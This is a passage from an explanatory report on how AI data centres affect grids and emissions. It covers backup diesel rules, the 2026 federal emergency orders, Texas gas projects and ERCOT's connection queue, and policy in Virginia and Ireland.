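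A narrower exception survived, which EPA promoted in May 2025. Under EPA's *Use of Backup Generators to Maintain the Reliability of the Electric Grid* (2025), an owner may be paid to run an engine for up to 50 hours if a local grid operator calls on it to prevent a voltage collapse or an overloaded line that could cut off supply in the area. The power must stay on site or support the local network. EPA confirmed that a programme run by the utility Duke Energy qualifies. Utility Dive reports that the exception does not cover programmes run by regional grid operators such as PJM, whose territory includes the country's largest data centre market.

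Even so, Tier 2 diesel generators at Virginia data centres took part in demand response during a heatwave in June 2025, according to Latitude Media.

Virginia's regulators used to exclude planned power cuts from the definition of an emergency, so a data centre could not run emergency engines while a utility upgraded a line. Virginia DEQ's *Sudden and Reasonably Unforeseeable Events in the Context of Planned Electric Outages* (2026), which took effect on 3 January 2026, allows the engines to run during some planned cuts. Trinity Consultants' *VDEQ Proposes Guidance Document Clarifying When Emergency Generators Are Allowed to Operate* (2025) explains that these are cuts that the site cannot control and learns of at short notice. The proposal drew 411 public comments. Patrick Fanning, a lawyer at the Chesapeake Bay Foundation, objected in Inside Climate News' *Virginia Regulators Weigh Expanded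 Use of Data Center's Polluting Generators* that companies should plan for a planned outage instead of treating it as an emergency.

In April 2026 Virginia raised its standard for new engines. When regulators write a data centre's permit, they now presume that both emergency and non-emergency generators need controls equivalent to Tier 4. Axios reports that a state law also requires cleaner generators at data centres that apply for permits after 1 July 2026. Neither change reduces emissions from the thousands of Tier 2 engines already in place.

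### What happened under the 2026 emergency orders?

The biggest change came from the Department of Energy. Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the energy secretary order plants to run in an emergency, and past secretaries mostly used it for power stations. In December 2025 the current secretary, Chris Wright, complained that 35 GW of backup generators were "just sitting there", according to Wittenberg (2026), *Wright uses deep freeze to unleash data center generators*. On 22 January 2026, as Winter Storm Fern approached, Wright invited grid operators to request orders letting them use those generators.

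ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, received an order two days later, and PJM and Duke Energy received theirs on 26 January. PJM obtained more orders during hot spells from May to September and another for 13 to 16 October, which was its ninth of the year by Souder's count.

The terms were similar each time. The July version, the Department of Energy's *PJM Interconnection, L.L.C. Order No. 202-26-33A Regarding Backup Generation Resources* (2026), allowed PJM to call on backup generators only as a last resort, just before or during the stage of an emergency when a grid operator cuts off customers. It exempted hospitals, emergency call centres, water works and similar sites. PJM had to report within a day every generator it used. EPA treats running under such an order as an emergency, so the hours have no limit and do not count towards the 50.

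As of 15 October, PJM had not used this authority, according to Souder. It came closest on 2 July, when demand set a preliminary record of about 168,000 MW and, according to the department, evening conditions nearly forced PJM to call on the generators. In Texas, ERCOT's *January 24 and 25, 2026, DOE 202(c) Orders* (2026) describes when the operator could have directed generators to run but does not mention any that did.

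The exception is Florida, where more than 100 local organisations ran about 300 MW of backup generators during a cold snap on 2 February, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Prevented Blackouts & Saved American Lives During Winter Storms* (2026). Those generators made up less than 1% of the 35 GW that Wright wanted to use. The only users the department describes are hundreds of Publix grocery stores. Even if all 300 MW had run for ten hours, the generators would have emitted about 2,400 tonnes of carbon dioxide.

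In October the Department of Energy estimated that more than 35 GW of backup generation remained unused nationwide (*Energy Secretary Secures Mid-Atlantic Grid Ahead of Anticipated Stressed System Conditions*, 2026). That is well below the 55 GW that the Better Data Center Project counts at data centres alone. A data centre that switches to diesel frees only the power it was drawing from the grid, so neither figure shows how much relief a grid could get. For PJM, the relief is at most the 11 GW of data centre load on its system.

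Ordinary demand response may be adding more diesel hours than the emergency orders. PJM called on demand-response customers on 15 days between the start of 2025 and mid-October 2026, nine of them in 2026, compared with eight days from 2015 to 2024. Some of those customers run generators instead of using less power, but PJM's figures do not separate them.

### What if the generators ran all year?

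Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University simulated 35 GW of backup generators running all year and estimated that they would cause about 500 more deaths a year than the same amount of electricity from the grid.

In this extreme case, the engines would generate about 307 TWh, more than all American data centres used in 2025. At 0.79 kg per kWh, they would emit 242 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, or 16% of what the US power sector emits. They would burn about 24 billion gallons of diesel, roughly two-fifths of all the diesel and heating oil the country uses. No permit for emergency engines allows anything close to this, and at current prices the fuel alone would cost several times as much as grid power.

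If deaths fell in proportion to running time, 50 hours a year would cause about three deaths, and 500 hours about 29. Actual deaths per hour could be higher, because grid operators are most likely to need the engines during summer heatwaves, when ozone is already high, and most of all around a few large clusters of data centres. The simulation is useful mainly as an upper limit on the harm from the 35 GW.

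### How much could a few flexible hours help the grid?

Using backup generators more often could help data centres connect to the grid sooner. Power companies build grids for the few hours of highest demand, so grids have spare capacity most of the time. On a grid that can supply 10,000 MW, a new 1,000 MW data centre causes a shortage only when everyone else uses more than 9,000 MW. If the data centre can cut its draw in those hours by running its generators, the grid can serve it without new power plants.

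Norris, Profeta and colleagues at Duke University estimated how much new load this would allow in *Rethinking Load Growth* (2025). They used several years of hourly demand data from 22 grid areas that cover about 95% of US peak demand, and assumed that each area could supply its highest past seasonal peak again. They then added a constant new load and cut it back whenever the total would have exceeded that peak. The last column of the table is a simple calculation from their results.

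| Share of the new load's yearly energy cut | New load the grids could take | Hours a year with some cut | Average length of a cut | Equivalent hours at zero load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 GW | 85 | 1.7 hours | 22 |
| 0.5% | 98 GW | 177 | 2.1 hours | 44 |
| 1% | 126 GW | 366 | 2.5 hours | 88 |

The last column is much lower than the third because the new loads could keep at least half of their power in nearly 90% of the hours with a cut.

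These are estimates of spare generating capacity, and they leave out the limits of power lines. A grid may have enough plants for a new data centre and still be unable to get power to it, and missing lines and substations are among the main reasons developers wait. The estimates also assume that the plants that met past peaks will always be available, which is doubtful. In the week of PJM's October order, the weather was warm but not extreme. PJM was short of power because about 61,000 MW of plants were out of service, most of them for planned maintenance, which left it with 66% of its generating fleet. A steady new load uses the spare capacity that plant owners rely on to do maintenance in spring and autumn.

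### Diesel, batteries or paused computing?

Diesel could cover the hours in the Duke study with little effect on the climate. At the 0.25% level, the 100 MW site would generate about 2,200 MWh on its engines and emit 1,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide. If all 76 GW of new load did the same, the engines would emit about 1.3 million tonnes. Supplying the new load for the rest of the year would emit around 245 million tonnes at today's average US grid intensity, so the growth in demand matters far more to the climate than the fuel that covers the peaks.

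The law is a bigger obstacle. By rotating its engines, an operator could keep each one under 50 hours at the 0.25% and 0.5% levels, but not at 1%. Even then, the 50 paid hours are only for local emergencies, so a data centre in PJM cannot use them for a regional programme. To run routinely when demand is high, a site needs certified Tier 4 engines or a power source other than diesel.

A four-hour battery outlasts the average cut at every level in the Duke study. It costs about $1,300 per kilowatt, against about $1,000 for a diesel generator, though Latitude Media says fuel and maintenance make diesel more expensive in the long run. If the battery charges from a grid that emits 400 kg per MWh and loses 15% of the energy, using it causes about 470 kg of emissions per MWh, two-fifths less than diesel, and none at the site itself. Charging at night or at midday can reduce that further.

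A four-hour battery cannot power a data centre through a two-day outage. Most operators who buy one for flexibility will therefore keep all their diesel engines but run them for fewer hours. Aurora Energy Research, a consultancy, has argued that batteries can also steady a site's power and ease congestion on nearby lines, according to a summary of Inside Climate News (2025).

The cleanest option is to do less computing for an hour or two. *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* (Colangelo et al., 2025) reports a trial of this on 256 GPUs at a data centre in Phoenix. Software slowed or paused less urgent jobs, cutting the cluster's power by 25% for three hours while more urgent jobs still met their agreed performance levels. The trial was tiny compared with a 100 MW site, and a 25% cut would not be enough in every hour the Duke study covers. Training jobs are the easiest to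 pause because they can save their progress and resume, while chatbot users expect an immediate answer.

Operators have a financial incentive to run diesel generators rather than pause work. At Cleanview's estimate of $10 billion to $12 billion of revenue a year per gigawatt, each megawatt-hour of AI computing earns roughly $1,100 to $1,400, while the diesel to generate a megawatt-hour costs about $310 at $4 a gallon. Pausing work is still cheap compared with waiting for a grid connection. Cutting the 100 MW site's energy use by 0.25% would lose $2.5 million to $3 million a year, out of more than $1 billion in revenue.

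Grid operators may soon take the choice away from the companies. In July 2026, PJM's board proposed plans for curtailing data centres (Howland, 2026, *PJM board proposes backstop capacity auction, data center curtailment plans*), and Texas has passed its own law on large loads. Cummins says customers are again interested in certified Tier 4 generators as demand response becomes mandatory. Those engines would emit about a tenth of the nitrogen oxides of the Tier 2 models, but they could legally run for far more hours.

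## What does data centre demand mean for emissions in Texas?

Developers plan more gas plants for data centres in Texas than in any other state. The state's wind, solar and battery capacity is also among the fastest-growing in the United States. A new data centre's effect on emissions there depends mainly on whether gas plants or renewables and batteries supply its power.

### A grid that is getting cleaner and bigger

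According to EIA, gas plants supplied about 43% of the electricity on ERCOT's grid in the first nine months of 2025, and wind and solar farms supplied about 36%. Coal and nuclear plants supplied most of the rest. That mix implies emissions of roughly 300 kg of carbon dioxide per MWh, below the national average of 369 kg. ERCOT's customers use close to 490 TWh a year, so the grid's power plants emit about 150 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year.

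Emissions per unit of electricity have fallen, but total emissions have probably changed little. Over those nine months, ERCOT's customers used about 70 TWh more than in the same months of 2021. Wind and solar farms generated about 56 TWh more, which covered about four-fifths of the growth. Gas plants covered the rest and also replaced some coal power.

Batteries now store midday solar power and release it in the evening, when demand is still high and the sun has set. Peak demand on the grid has grown more slowly than total demand. In mid-2026, the record was still the 85,508 MW set on 10 August 2023, according to ERCOT (2026).

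### Why developers choose Texas

Oil drillers in the Permian Basin of West Texas often produce more by-product gas than the pipelines can carry, so gas there is cheap and its price has at times fallen below zero. Land is cheap too, and the state issues many air permits quickly. ERCOT's grid has only small links to its neighbours and is largely outside the control of federal energy regulators, so Texas can set its own rules for connecting power plants and customers.

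The Texas Tribune counted 335 data centres operating in the state and at least 248 planned (Cobler, 2026, *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them*). Kent Draper of IREN, an Australian developer with sites in West Texas, told Floodlight that power is so scarce that even the largest technology companies will overlook their renewable energy goals (*Data centers are building their own gas power plants in Texas*).

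### Why the 474 GW queue is not a forecast

By August 2026, large customers had asked to connect about 474 GW to ERCOT's grid, more than five times its record peak demand. The queue was 63 GW at the end of 2024 and 226 GW in November 2025, according to Latitude Media's *ERCOT's large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year*. Data centres account for about 90% of the requests. If all of these data centres ran at full power all year, they would use about 3,700 TWh, nearly eight times what ERCOT's customers use now.

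Joining the queue costs very little. ABC13's *As data centers seek to tap Texas' energy* reports that a company needs only to fill out an information form. Some speculators hold a place without a customer or financing, and some developers file several requests for what will be one data centre. Very little of the requested capacity is in use:

| Stage | Date | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Requests to connect | August 2026 | 474 GW |
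| Submitted for ERCOT's first group study | August 2026 | about 205 GW |
| Approved to switch on | March 2026 | 9.0 GW |
| Observed in operation | March 2026 | 3.9 GW |

The last two figures come from ERCOT slides collected by lli-radar's *ERCOT · Large-load interconnection · the public record*, an unofficial tracker. The 205 GW figure is an estimate by a lawyer at Bracewell (2026), which advises energy companies.

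ERCOT is using the group study, called Batch Zero, to try to separate real projects from speculative ones. It used to study requests one at a time, but Batch Zero assesses about 300 customers of 75 MW or more together to see how much new demand the power lines can carry. Applicants must show that they control a site and must post financial security of $50,000 per megawatt, according to Inside Climate News' *ERCOT Says Abbott's Data Center Audit Will Be Done in December*. For a 100 MW site that is $5 million, less than two days' revenue by Cleanview's estimate of what AI data centres earn. Even so, only about 44 GW of the nearly 300 GW pipeline at Oncor, the state's largest utility, qualified, according to Utility Dive.

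ERCOT considered scaling down connection requests to match the share of past projects that had connected. It decided instead to plan new power lines around the customers that qualify for Batch Zero, as Data Center Frontier's *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test* explains. That is a firmer basis than the queue, but a qualified site can still lose its tenant or open at half its planned size.

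### The governor's pause

On 3 August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott ordered the Public Utility Commission of Texas and ERCOT to audit every data centre in the connection process before any could go ahead. According to *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (Office of the Texas Governor, 2026), developers must disclose their public subsidies, power supply, water use, ownership and measures to limit the effect on neighbours. They must also state the type of any on-site generation they plan, but not its emissions.

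Abbott, who was running for re-election, had courted the industry. A June poll by the University of Texas and the Texas Politics Project found that 56% of Texans opposed building data centres in their communities. Abbott's opponent, Gina Hinojosa, called the audit a late response to voters' concerns.

The order pauses only ERCOT's approvals to switch on data centres and cryptocurrency mines of 75 MW or more. Other industrial customers can still connect, as can data centres and mines of 25 to 75 MW. Utilities expect 157 of these smaller sites, with a combined demand of 8.8 GW, according to ERCOT (2026). Developers may keep building while they wait, according to a law firm's note in The Texas Lawbook.

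The pause immediately held up 17 large customers, mostly data centres, that needed only final approval. Their peak demand would reach 6.6 GW over about five years. BloombergNEF estimated that the audit could delay 49.8 GW and cost developers up to $15 billion (Patel, 2026, *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*). That is at most about $300 million per gigawatt, or roughly ten days of the revenue that Cleanview estimates for a running site.

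On 3 September ERCOT told utilities which projects it had provisionally accepted into Batch Zero. It planned to file its audit reports by 10 December, a week before the commission meets to discuss them, and had not published them by 7 December. ERCOT has said it will miss the 9 April 2027 deadline for the grid study that should follow, according to Utility Dive's *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor's data center audit by December* (2026). The state legislature meets in 2027 and could delay connections further.

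For emissions, the most important feature of the pause is that it generally doesn't cover sites with no grid connection (ERCOT, 2026). A developer who builds an off-grid gas plant therefore doesn't have to wait for the audit. Abbott has encouraged developers to stay off the grid, telling ABC News that data centres "must not take power from the Texas power grid". The policy is meant to protect households from shortages and higher bills, but it also pushes developers towards on-site gas, while much of the new power proposed for the grid is solar.

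### The gas projects

Texas had 81.7 GW of gas power plants in operation in the summer of 2026, another 99.4 GW in development and 22.4 GW that developers had only recently announced. These figures come from Global Energy Monitor, as reported in Inside Climate News' *Data Center Developers in Texas Plan Massive New Gas Power Projects*. The 12 largest planned projects are all for data centres. Jenny Martos, who runs Global Energy Monitor's gas plant tracker, said it was "nearly impossible" to tell which proposals had a real chance.

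Of the 74 plants that Bird and colleagues counted nationally, 32 are in Texas. They could emit more than 287 million short tons (about 260 million tonnes) of greenhouse gas a year, according to The Texas Tribune. That is about 1.7 times what all the power plants on ERCOT's grid emit now. Both figures assume that every plant gets built and runs at its permitted maximum.

The last column of the table divides each project's emissions limit by the electricity it would generate at full power all year.

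| Project | Gas capacity | Yearly limit, permitted or proposed | Tonnes per MWh at full power |
|---|---|---|---|
| GW Ranch, Pecos County | 7.65 GW | 33 million short tons | 0.45 |
| Project Matador, 2025 application | 6 GW | 24 million short tons | 0.41 |
| Project Matador, as Bird and colleagues count it | 11.2 GW | over 40 million short tons | 0.37 |
| Nexus, Hubbard | 5.23 GW | 22 million short tons | 0.44 |
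| Stargate, Abilene, as built | 0.36 GW | 1.6 million short tons | 0.46 |

GW Ranch, near Fort Stockton in West Texas, received the largest air pollution permit of any US project in 2026. The developer, Pacifico Energy, has sold the project to Amazon. Reports disagree about its size. Route Fifty's *In the West Texas oil patch, companies plan gas power plants* (2026) gives 7.65 GW, while BriefGlance's *Texas Greenlights Record 7.65 GW Plant to Power America's AI Boom* attributes the 33 million tons of emissions to a draft permit for 5 GW of the project.

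The 5 GW figure may be the data centre load and 7.65 GW the generating capacity, including spare machines. Capacity would then exceed the load by 53%, within the 30 to 70% that the IEA gives for off-grid sites. The emissions limit of 33 million short tons also fits this explanation. The plant will mainly use simple-cycle turbines, which emit about 0.58 tonnes per MWh, so it would reach the limit by running at 77% of its full output. Pacifico chose these turbines partly because they need no outside water, which may matter more in a dry county than the fuel that a combined-cycle plant would save.

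Fermi America's Project Matador would be much cleaner per unit of electricity. Its application lists 90 combined-cycle turbines, and both of its emissions totals, 24 and 40 million tons, match that technology. The second is higher because it covers a larger plant. The project had no tenant in April 2026, so it may emit nothing for some time. Burning the gas that Nexus has contracted for so far would emit roughly 3 million short tons a year, not 22 million.

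Chevron plans a 2.5 to 5 GW gas complex in the Permian Basin to supply only data centres, with Microsoft as the prospective customer. In the Texas Panhandle, Google is backing a campus at Goodnight, where 930 MW of aeroderivative turbines would emit up to about 4.7 million tonnes a year if they ran full-time at the average simple-cycle emission rate. Good aeroderivative turbines are more efficient than the average simple-cycle turbine, so actual emissions should be lower.

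Smaller companies have applied to build some very large engine plants. Roman Energy Center's application lists 640 gas-fired generators that could emit 8 million tons a year. The Kilby plant in West Texas would combine two combined-cycle turbines with 15 simple-cycle ones and emit up to 12 million tons a year. According to its application, the simple-cycle units are essential because the data centre's demand changes quickly. Batteries can also absorb fast swings in demand, as xAI's Memphis site showed.

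### Building before the public hears about it

A large new source of air pollution in Texas normally needs a major permit, which requires the best available pollution controls, an environmental review and a period for public comment. Smaller sources can use a faster "standard permit" or "permit by rule", which are open to any operator that meets general conditions set in advance. The state uses these for sites such as petrol stations and dry cleaners, and neighbours often get no notice.

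Floodlight's *Planned Texas data centers could emit more greenhouse gases than many countries* (2026) found that at least 38 Texas data centres had obtained minor permits for on-site power since 2024, covering more than 2,100 backup diesel generators. More than half had estimated nitrogen oxide emissions just below the level that triggers a fuller review. CyrusOne estimated 249.1 tons a year for its data centre in Whitney, where the threshold is 250, and Vantage estimated 99.8 tons for a site near San Antonio, where the threshold is 100.

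OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene started the same way. Its developer, Crusoe, used minor permits in 2024 for 10 gas turbines and 62 diesel generators, then applied a year later for a major permit to add 41 turbines and 18 generators. Omaira Garcia, whose home is about 500 yards from the power plant, told Floodlight that nobody had mentioned the project until well after construction began. Bruce Buckheit, a former head of air enforcement at EPA, said the developer should have put everything in one application. EPA's handbooks call a minor permit that precedes a planned major one a "sham permit".

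Crusoe replied that the project had paid for fire trucks, schools and roads in Abilene, and that the 10 turbines would serve only as backup. Their permits allow continuous use, so emissions depend on whether Crusoe limits them to backup. If the 360 MW plant ran for 100 hours a year, it would emit about 21,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide, roughly 1.5% of the 1.6 million short tons its permits allow.

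The state environment agency told Floodlight that it had carried out more than 100,000 investigations in 2025 and that its small number of enforcement cases reflected high compliance. Kathryn Guerra, who used to work there, said the agency had resolved only 39 of more than 1,400 cases in its backlog over the past year.

Texas also has a generous limit on backup engines. Its permit by rule lets a standby engine run for up to 10% of the normal yearly hours of the equipment it supports, which is 876 hours for a data centre that runs all year. A 100 MW site that ran on its engines for all 876 hours would emit about 69,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide, about a quarter of the emissions from running it on ERCOT's grid for a full year. Federal rules still limit non-emergency use to 100 hours a year, and nothing suggests that operators come near the Texas limit.

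The developers' estimates assume the generators run for far fewer hours. Floodlight found that the generators may emit nearly 2,500 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, or about 1.2 tons each. A 2.5 MW engine at the federal Tier 2 limit would emit 1.2 tons in about 70 hours. If Texas relied on these engines during long power shortages, the pollution could be many times higher than the estimates that qualified the sites for minor permits.

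### Senate Bill 6 and the Texas Energy Fund

Texas has passed two laws that affect how data centres get their power. Senate Bill 6, which Governor Greg Abbott signed in June 2025, sets rules for customers that need 75 MW or more from ERCOT's grid. Developers must pay for grid-connection studies, show a financial commitment and disclose whether they have filed similar connection requests elsewhere. The law also requires state approval before a new data centre takes power directly from an existing power station, because such deals could leave the grid short of power.

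Senate Bill 6 also requires data centres that connect after 2025 to have equipment that lets a utility switch them off when the grid runs short. Before that point, ERCOT can direct some sites to cut their demand or use their backup generators. This gives the state a standing power similar to the one ERCOT held for a few days under the federal emergency order of January 2026. The extra diesel emissions will be small if shortages stay rare. The rule could even reduce emissions if it lets more data centres connect without new gas plants for peak hours.

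The Texas Energy Fund, created in 2023, lends public money at low interest to developers of new gas plants. The legislature provided a total of $10 billion in 2023 and 2025 and set aside nothing comparable for wind or solar farms, according to The Texas Tribune's *Developers propose more than 100 new gas power plants in Texas* (2025). After the blackouts of 2021, supporters want plants that can run on a still winter night. The fund is for plants that mainly supply the grid, so it affects data centres indirectly, by raising the share of gas in the power they buy. Hobbs (2025) told ERCOT's board in *System Planning and Weatherization Update* that the first plant with a loan from the fund had received approval to connect by December 2025.

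Despite the state's loans for gas plants, solar farms and batteries made up 77% of the 1,999 requests to connect new generation that Hobbs reported. Many projects in that queue will never be built, and gas proposals are increasing. Developers proposed 17 new gas plants in 60 days in the spring of 2026, according to New Project Media's *ERCOT large-load requests climb to 438 GW*.

### Two ways to power 10 GW

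Ten gigawatts of new data centres would be about 2% of ERCOT's queue. Running at full power all year, they would use 87.6 TWh, adding 18% to the grid's current demand. The table compares off-grid gas plants with grid power, using Hausfather's emission rates, which include methane leaks. It leaves out line losses, which would add about 4% to the grid figures.

| Source of the power | kg CO2e per MWh | Million tonnes a year |
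|---|---|---|
| Off-grid, with the equipment developers have chosen so far | 680 | 60 |
| Off-grid, all combined-cycle | 455 | 40 |
| Grid, existing plants run harder | about 680 | 60 |
| Grid, new combined-cycle plants | 455 | 40 |
| Grid, half new wind and solar, half new combined-cycle | 228 | 20 |
| Grid, 80% new wind and solar, 20% new combined-cycle | 91 | 8 |

The figure for existing plants is EPA's non-baseload rate for ERCOT, 576 kg per MWh, plus about 100 kg for methane leaks, assuming gas plants supply about four-fifths of the extra power. The last row is based on the assumption that wind and solar will meet the same share of the new demand as they met of ERCOT's demand growth from 2021 to 2025.

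Connecting data centres to the grid instead of running them on off-grid gas may not cut emissions in the first few years, because most of the extra power will come from existing plants. The choice affects emissions only once developers build new plants to meet the demand. Off-grid gas would then emit about 52 million tonnes a year more than a mostly renewable supply, a difference equal to a third of what ERCOT's power plants emit now.

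If the grid served the 10 GW from existing plants for three years and then from the half-renewable mix for twelve, emissions over the fifteen years would be about 420 million tonnes. The total would be about 890 million if the sites stayed off-grid throughout, but also about 420 million if they joined the grid after three years and shut down their turbines. A "bridge" plant in Texas therefore adds little to emissions if it replaces grid power that would have come from existing plants and then closes, but a great deal if it keeps running.

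The other important assumption is that the new wind and solar farms are built because of the data centres. If they aren't, the grid option still adds nearly 60 million tonnes a year. Texas is a good place for data centres to prompt new clean power, because anyone can build a solar farm there and sell into an open market, and higher demand raises the price the farm earns. But Congress has ended the federal tax credits for most wind and solar farms that start construction after July 2026, and new power lines take years to build.

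Texas is also limited by how fast it can build. If solar farms alone supplied 80% of the 10 GW, the state would need about 32 GW of solar capacity, plus batteries for the night. ERCOT added about 23 GW of generation of all kinds in 2024 and 2025, and other customers' demand is growing too. Joshua Rhodes, an energy researcher at the University of Texas, told The Dallas Focal's *ERCOT to Release Audit on AI Data Centers' Impact* (2026) that the grid can grow to serve data centres well, but that quadrupling it in five years, as current requests could require, is unrealistic.

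Texas could add 10 GW of data centre demand to the grid over several years without much extra gas, but not 100 GW. Even at 10 GW, the state is making the cleaner outcome harder to reach by holding back large grid connections while off-grid plants go ahead. Abbott has said that in the 2027 session he will propose requiring new data centres to add generation that supports the grid. If lawmakers let that generation be a solar farm elsewhere in Texas, the result could be close to the table's last row. If they require a plant beside the data centre, most developers would probably build the gas plants in the table's first row.

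## How does the picture differ in Virginia, Ireland and Britain?

Texas has no law requiring power plants to cut their carbon dioxide emissions. Virginia, Ireland and Britain all have climate laws that affect electricity, and each faces many data centre projects. But the same 100 MW site would have a different effect in each place, because the grids burn different amounts of gas and officials have set different rules for on-site plants.

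### Virginia: new gas plants and a 2045 deadline

Virginia has more than 10 GW of data centres in operation, more than the next four markets in the world combined, according to *Data Center Siting & Transparency*, a briefing by four conservation groups. The chief executive of Dominion Energy Virginia's parent company told S&P Global that data centres account for 27% of demand at the utility, the state's largest. Dominion's grid is part of PJM, a regional grid where gas and coal plants still generate a large share of the power and nuclear plants supply most of the rest. PJM's average emissions are close to the national figure of 369 kg per MWh.

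The Virginia Clean Economy Act of 2020 requires the state's electric utilities to reach 100% clean energy by 2045, as Clean Virginia's *2024 Dominion IRP Issue Alert* (2025) notes. Gas plants should close by then, though a utility can ask regulators for an exemption if a closure would threaten reliability.

Even so, Dominion plans to build more gas plants. Its 2024 long-range plan proposed nearly 6 GW, according to *Dominion Doubles Down on Fossil Fuels in Integrated Resource Plan*, a statement by the clean energy business association Advanced Energy United. An October 2025 update added more gas and solar power and slowed the build-out of batteries, Andrews (2025) reported in *Dominion plans more natural gas, solar in 20-year forecast*. These plans don't commit the company to build anything. If it built 6 GW of combined-cycle plants and ran them at the national average of 57% of maximum output,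 they would emit about 12 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. Plants that run only at peak times would emit far less.

Dominion expects electricity use to double by 2045, according to the public broadcaster WHRO (2025). To find out how much of its plan is due to data centres, regulators wanted the company to model a least-cost plan and one that complies with the act, both without the growth in data centre demand (State Corporation Commission, 2025). Comparing plans with and without that growth is the closest a utility plan comes to an estimate of long-run marginal emissions.

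The doubling is small compared with the demand developers have contracted for. Beall and colleagues report that Dominion has contracts for 51 GW at various data centres and requests for 70 GW, with another 2 to 3 GW of requests arriving each month. But the utility has connected only about 1 GW a year for the past three years. At that pace, the contracted sites would take about 50 years to connect, so most would still be waiting at the 2045 deadline.

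Developers who won't wait for a grid connection can build their own gas plants, as Vantage did in Sterling. The act's clean energy requirement applies to utilities, so it probably doesn't cover a plant that supplies only its developer's own data centre. Slow grid connections could therefore move emissions from plants that must close by 2045 to plants with no closing date.

In Virginia, counties and cities usually decide alone whether a data centre goes ahead. Beall and colleagues argue that local officials cannot judge the effects on the grid or on regional air quality, and in 2026 they urged the state to consider a temporary pause on new approvals. The state's energy plan, released in October (Virginia Energy, 2026), still aims for a carbon-free power sector and relies on advanced nuclear plants and offshore wind in the long term.

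### Ireland: a fifth of the country's power

Data centres used 23% of Ireland's metered electricity in 2025, up from 5% in 2015, according to the CSO, the national statistics office. Their use rose 10% that year, to 7.7 TWh, while other customers' use rose 2%. Over the decade, data centres accounted for 77% of the country's growth in electricity use. The office identifies data centres partly by searching customer records for the names of known operators, so it may miss some.

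Gas supplied 47% of the electricity generated in Ireland in 2025 and wind supplied 40%, according to a separate CSO release. Ireland imported about a sixth of its supply. Electricity Maps' *Electricity Grid Review 2025* puts the average carbon intensity of the power Ireland consumed at 301 kg of CO2e per MWh, down from 352 a year earlier.

Ireland's emissions from energy industries, mostly power stations, fell by 7.1% in 2025 to a record low of 6.6 million tonnes, even as data centres grew (Irish Examiner's *Irish emissions goals unattainable on our current trajectory*). Part of the reduction came from importing more electricity, whose emissions count in the country that generates it.

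Irish law requires a 51% cut in emissions across the whole economy by 2030, with five-year carbon budgets that cap the total and a ceiling for each sector. The country used 99.6% of its first budget, 295 million tonnes for 2021 to 2025, according to *Ireland's Provisional Greenhouse Gas Emissions in 2025* (2026) from Ireland's Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The EPA (2026) projects a cut of at most 25% by 2030, even if the government carries out all its plans. It also projects that Ireland will exceed its second budget by 53 to 82 million tonnes, according to Green Awards' *Ireland's GHG emissions projections 2025–2055 define the commercial agenda*.

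### Ireland's rule on gas and renewables

For several years Ireland had an effective moratorium on new data centre connections around Dublin, where the grid was short of capacity. Some developers turned to the gas network instead. In February 2024 a minister told the Oireachtas (2024), Ireland's parliament, that 11 data centres had contracts for gas connections. Five had connected and fewer than three were using gas. By August 2025 the gas network company had 17 more applications from very large gas users, expected to be data centres or power stations. Their combined peak demand would match that of six 500 MW gas power stations, according to a briefing by the law firm Philip Lee, *CRU Proposed Direction on Interruptible Gas Connections* (2026).

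Irish government policy since July 2022 has opposed "islanded" data centres, which have no grid connection and run mainly on their own fossil fuel plants. It doesn't rule out on-site gas power for data centres that also have a grid connection. Planners refused Equinix's proposal for a gas-powered data centre in Dublin as "contrary to national climate obligations", the Irish Examiner's *Planning permission for Dublin data centre denied following appeal* reported. They later approved on-site gas for EdgeConneX because it had an agreement to connect to the grid, according to Echo Live's *Data centre operator successfully challenges decision to refuse it planning permission*.

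In December 2025 the Commission for Regulation of Utilities (CRU) replaced the moratorium with a new connection policy. A new data centre must provide generation or storage, on site or nearby, to match the maximum power it may draw from the grid, and that equipment must sell into the wholesale market. The data centre must also match at least 80% of its yearly electricity use with new Irish renewable projects that have had no state support. The renewable rule applies only to sites of 1 megavolt-ampere (about 1 MW) or more, and only to applications made after the decision, according to Philip Lee's *Re-balancing the Digital Bargain*.

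Developers get six years from the day a site is switched on to meet the renewable rule. If gas plants emitting 400 kg per MWh supply the 100 MW example site for those six years, they emit 2.1 million tonnes. After that, the site adds only 70,000 tonnes a year if each megawatt-hour from the new wind and solar farms replaces one from gas. The fifteen-year total would be about 2.7 million tonnes, roughly half of what it would be without the rule, and more than three-quarters of it would come in the first six years. A site that opens in 2027 need not meet the rule until 2033, after the second carbon budget has ended.

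The calculation is biased in the policy's favour because the rule requires only annual matching, which lets gas plants supply the site in calm weeks. Surplus wind power in stormy weeks cuts emissions only if the grid has gas plants running that it can turn down.

Hannah Daly, a professor of sustainable energy at University College Cork, argues in The Irish Times' *Data centre expansion policy prolongs reliance on fossil fuels* (2026) that renewables cannot grow fast enough to meet data centre demand and gas will fill the gap. The regulator has said up to 5.8 GW of data centre capacity could be added in the medium term. Running at half of full power, it would use about 25 TWh of electricity a year, three-quarters of what all of Ireland uses now. Gas plants supplying it would emit about 10 million tonnes a year, more than the country's energy industries emit today.

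However, the 5.8 GW figure is a market estimate, and past forecasts have been too high. EirGrid, the grid operator, projected that data centres would use 9.4 TWh in 2025. The statistics office measured 7.7 TWh, though the two may not count the same sites. Based on contracts already signed, EirGrid projects that data centres will use 14.6 TWh in 2034, or 31% of national demand.

Gas supply may limit growth before climate law does. If all 17 applicants connected on ordinary terms, the gas network could fall 9% short by 2033 on a day so cold that it is expected only once in 50 years. In June 2026 the regulator proposed letting the network company interrupt supply to new data centres at such times. Those data centres would then have to do less computing or use another energy source, possibly diesel.

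### The Irish court cases

Two court cases have tested whether the carbon budgets limit individual data centres. One concerned a site near Ennis, in the west of Ireland, with a 120 MW gas plant that would supply two-thirds of its power. At the combined-cycle rate, the plant would emit up to about 420,000 tonnes a year. According to Daly, the site is projected to emit 10 to 20% of the electricity sector's ceiling for 2030.

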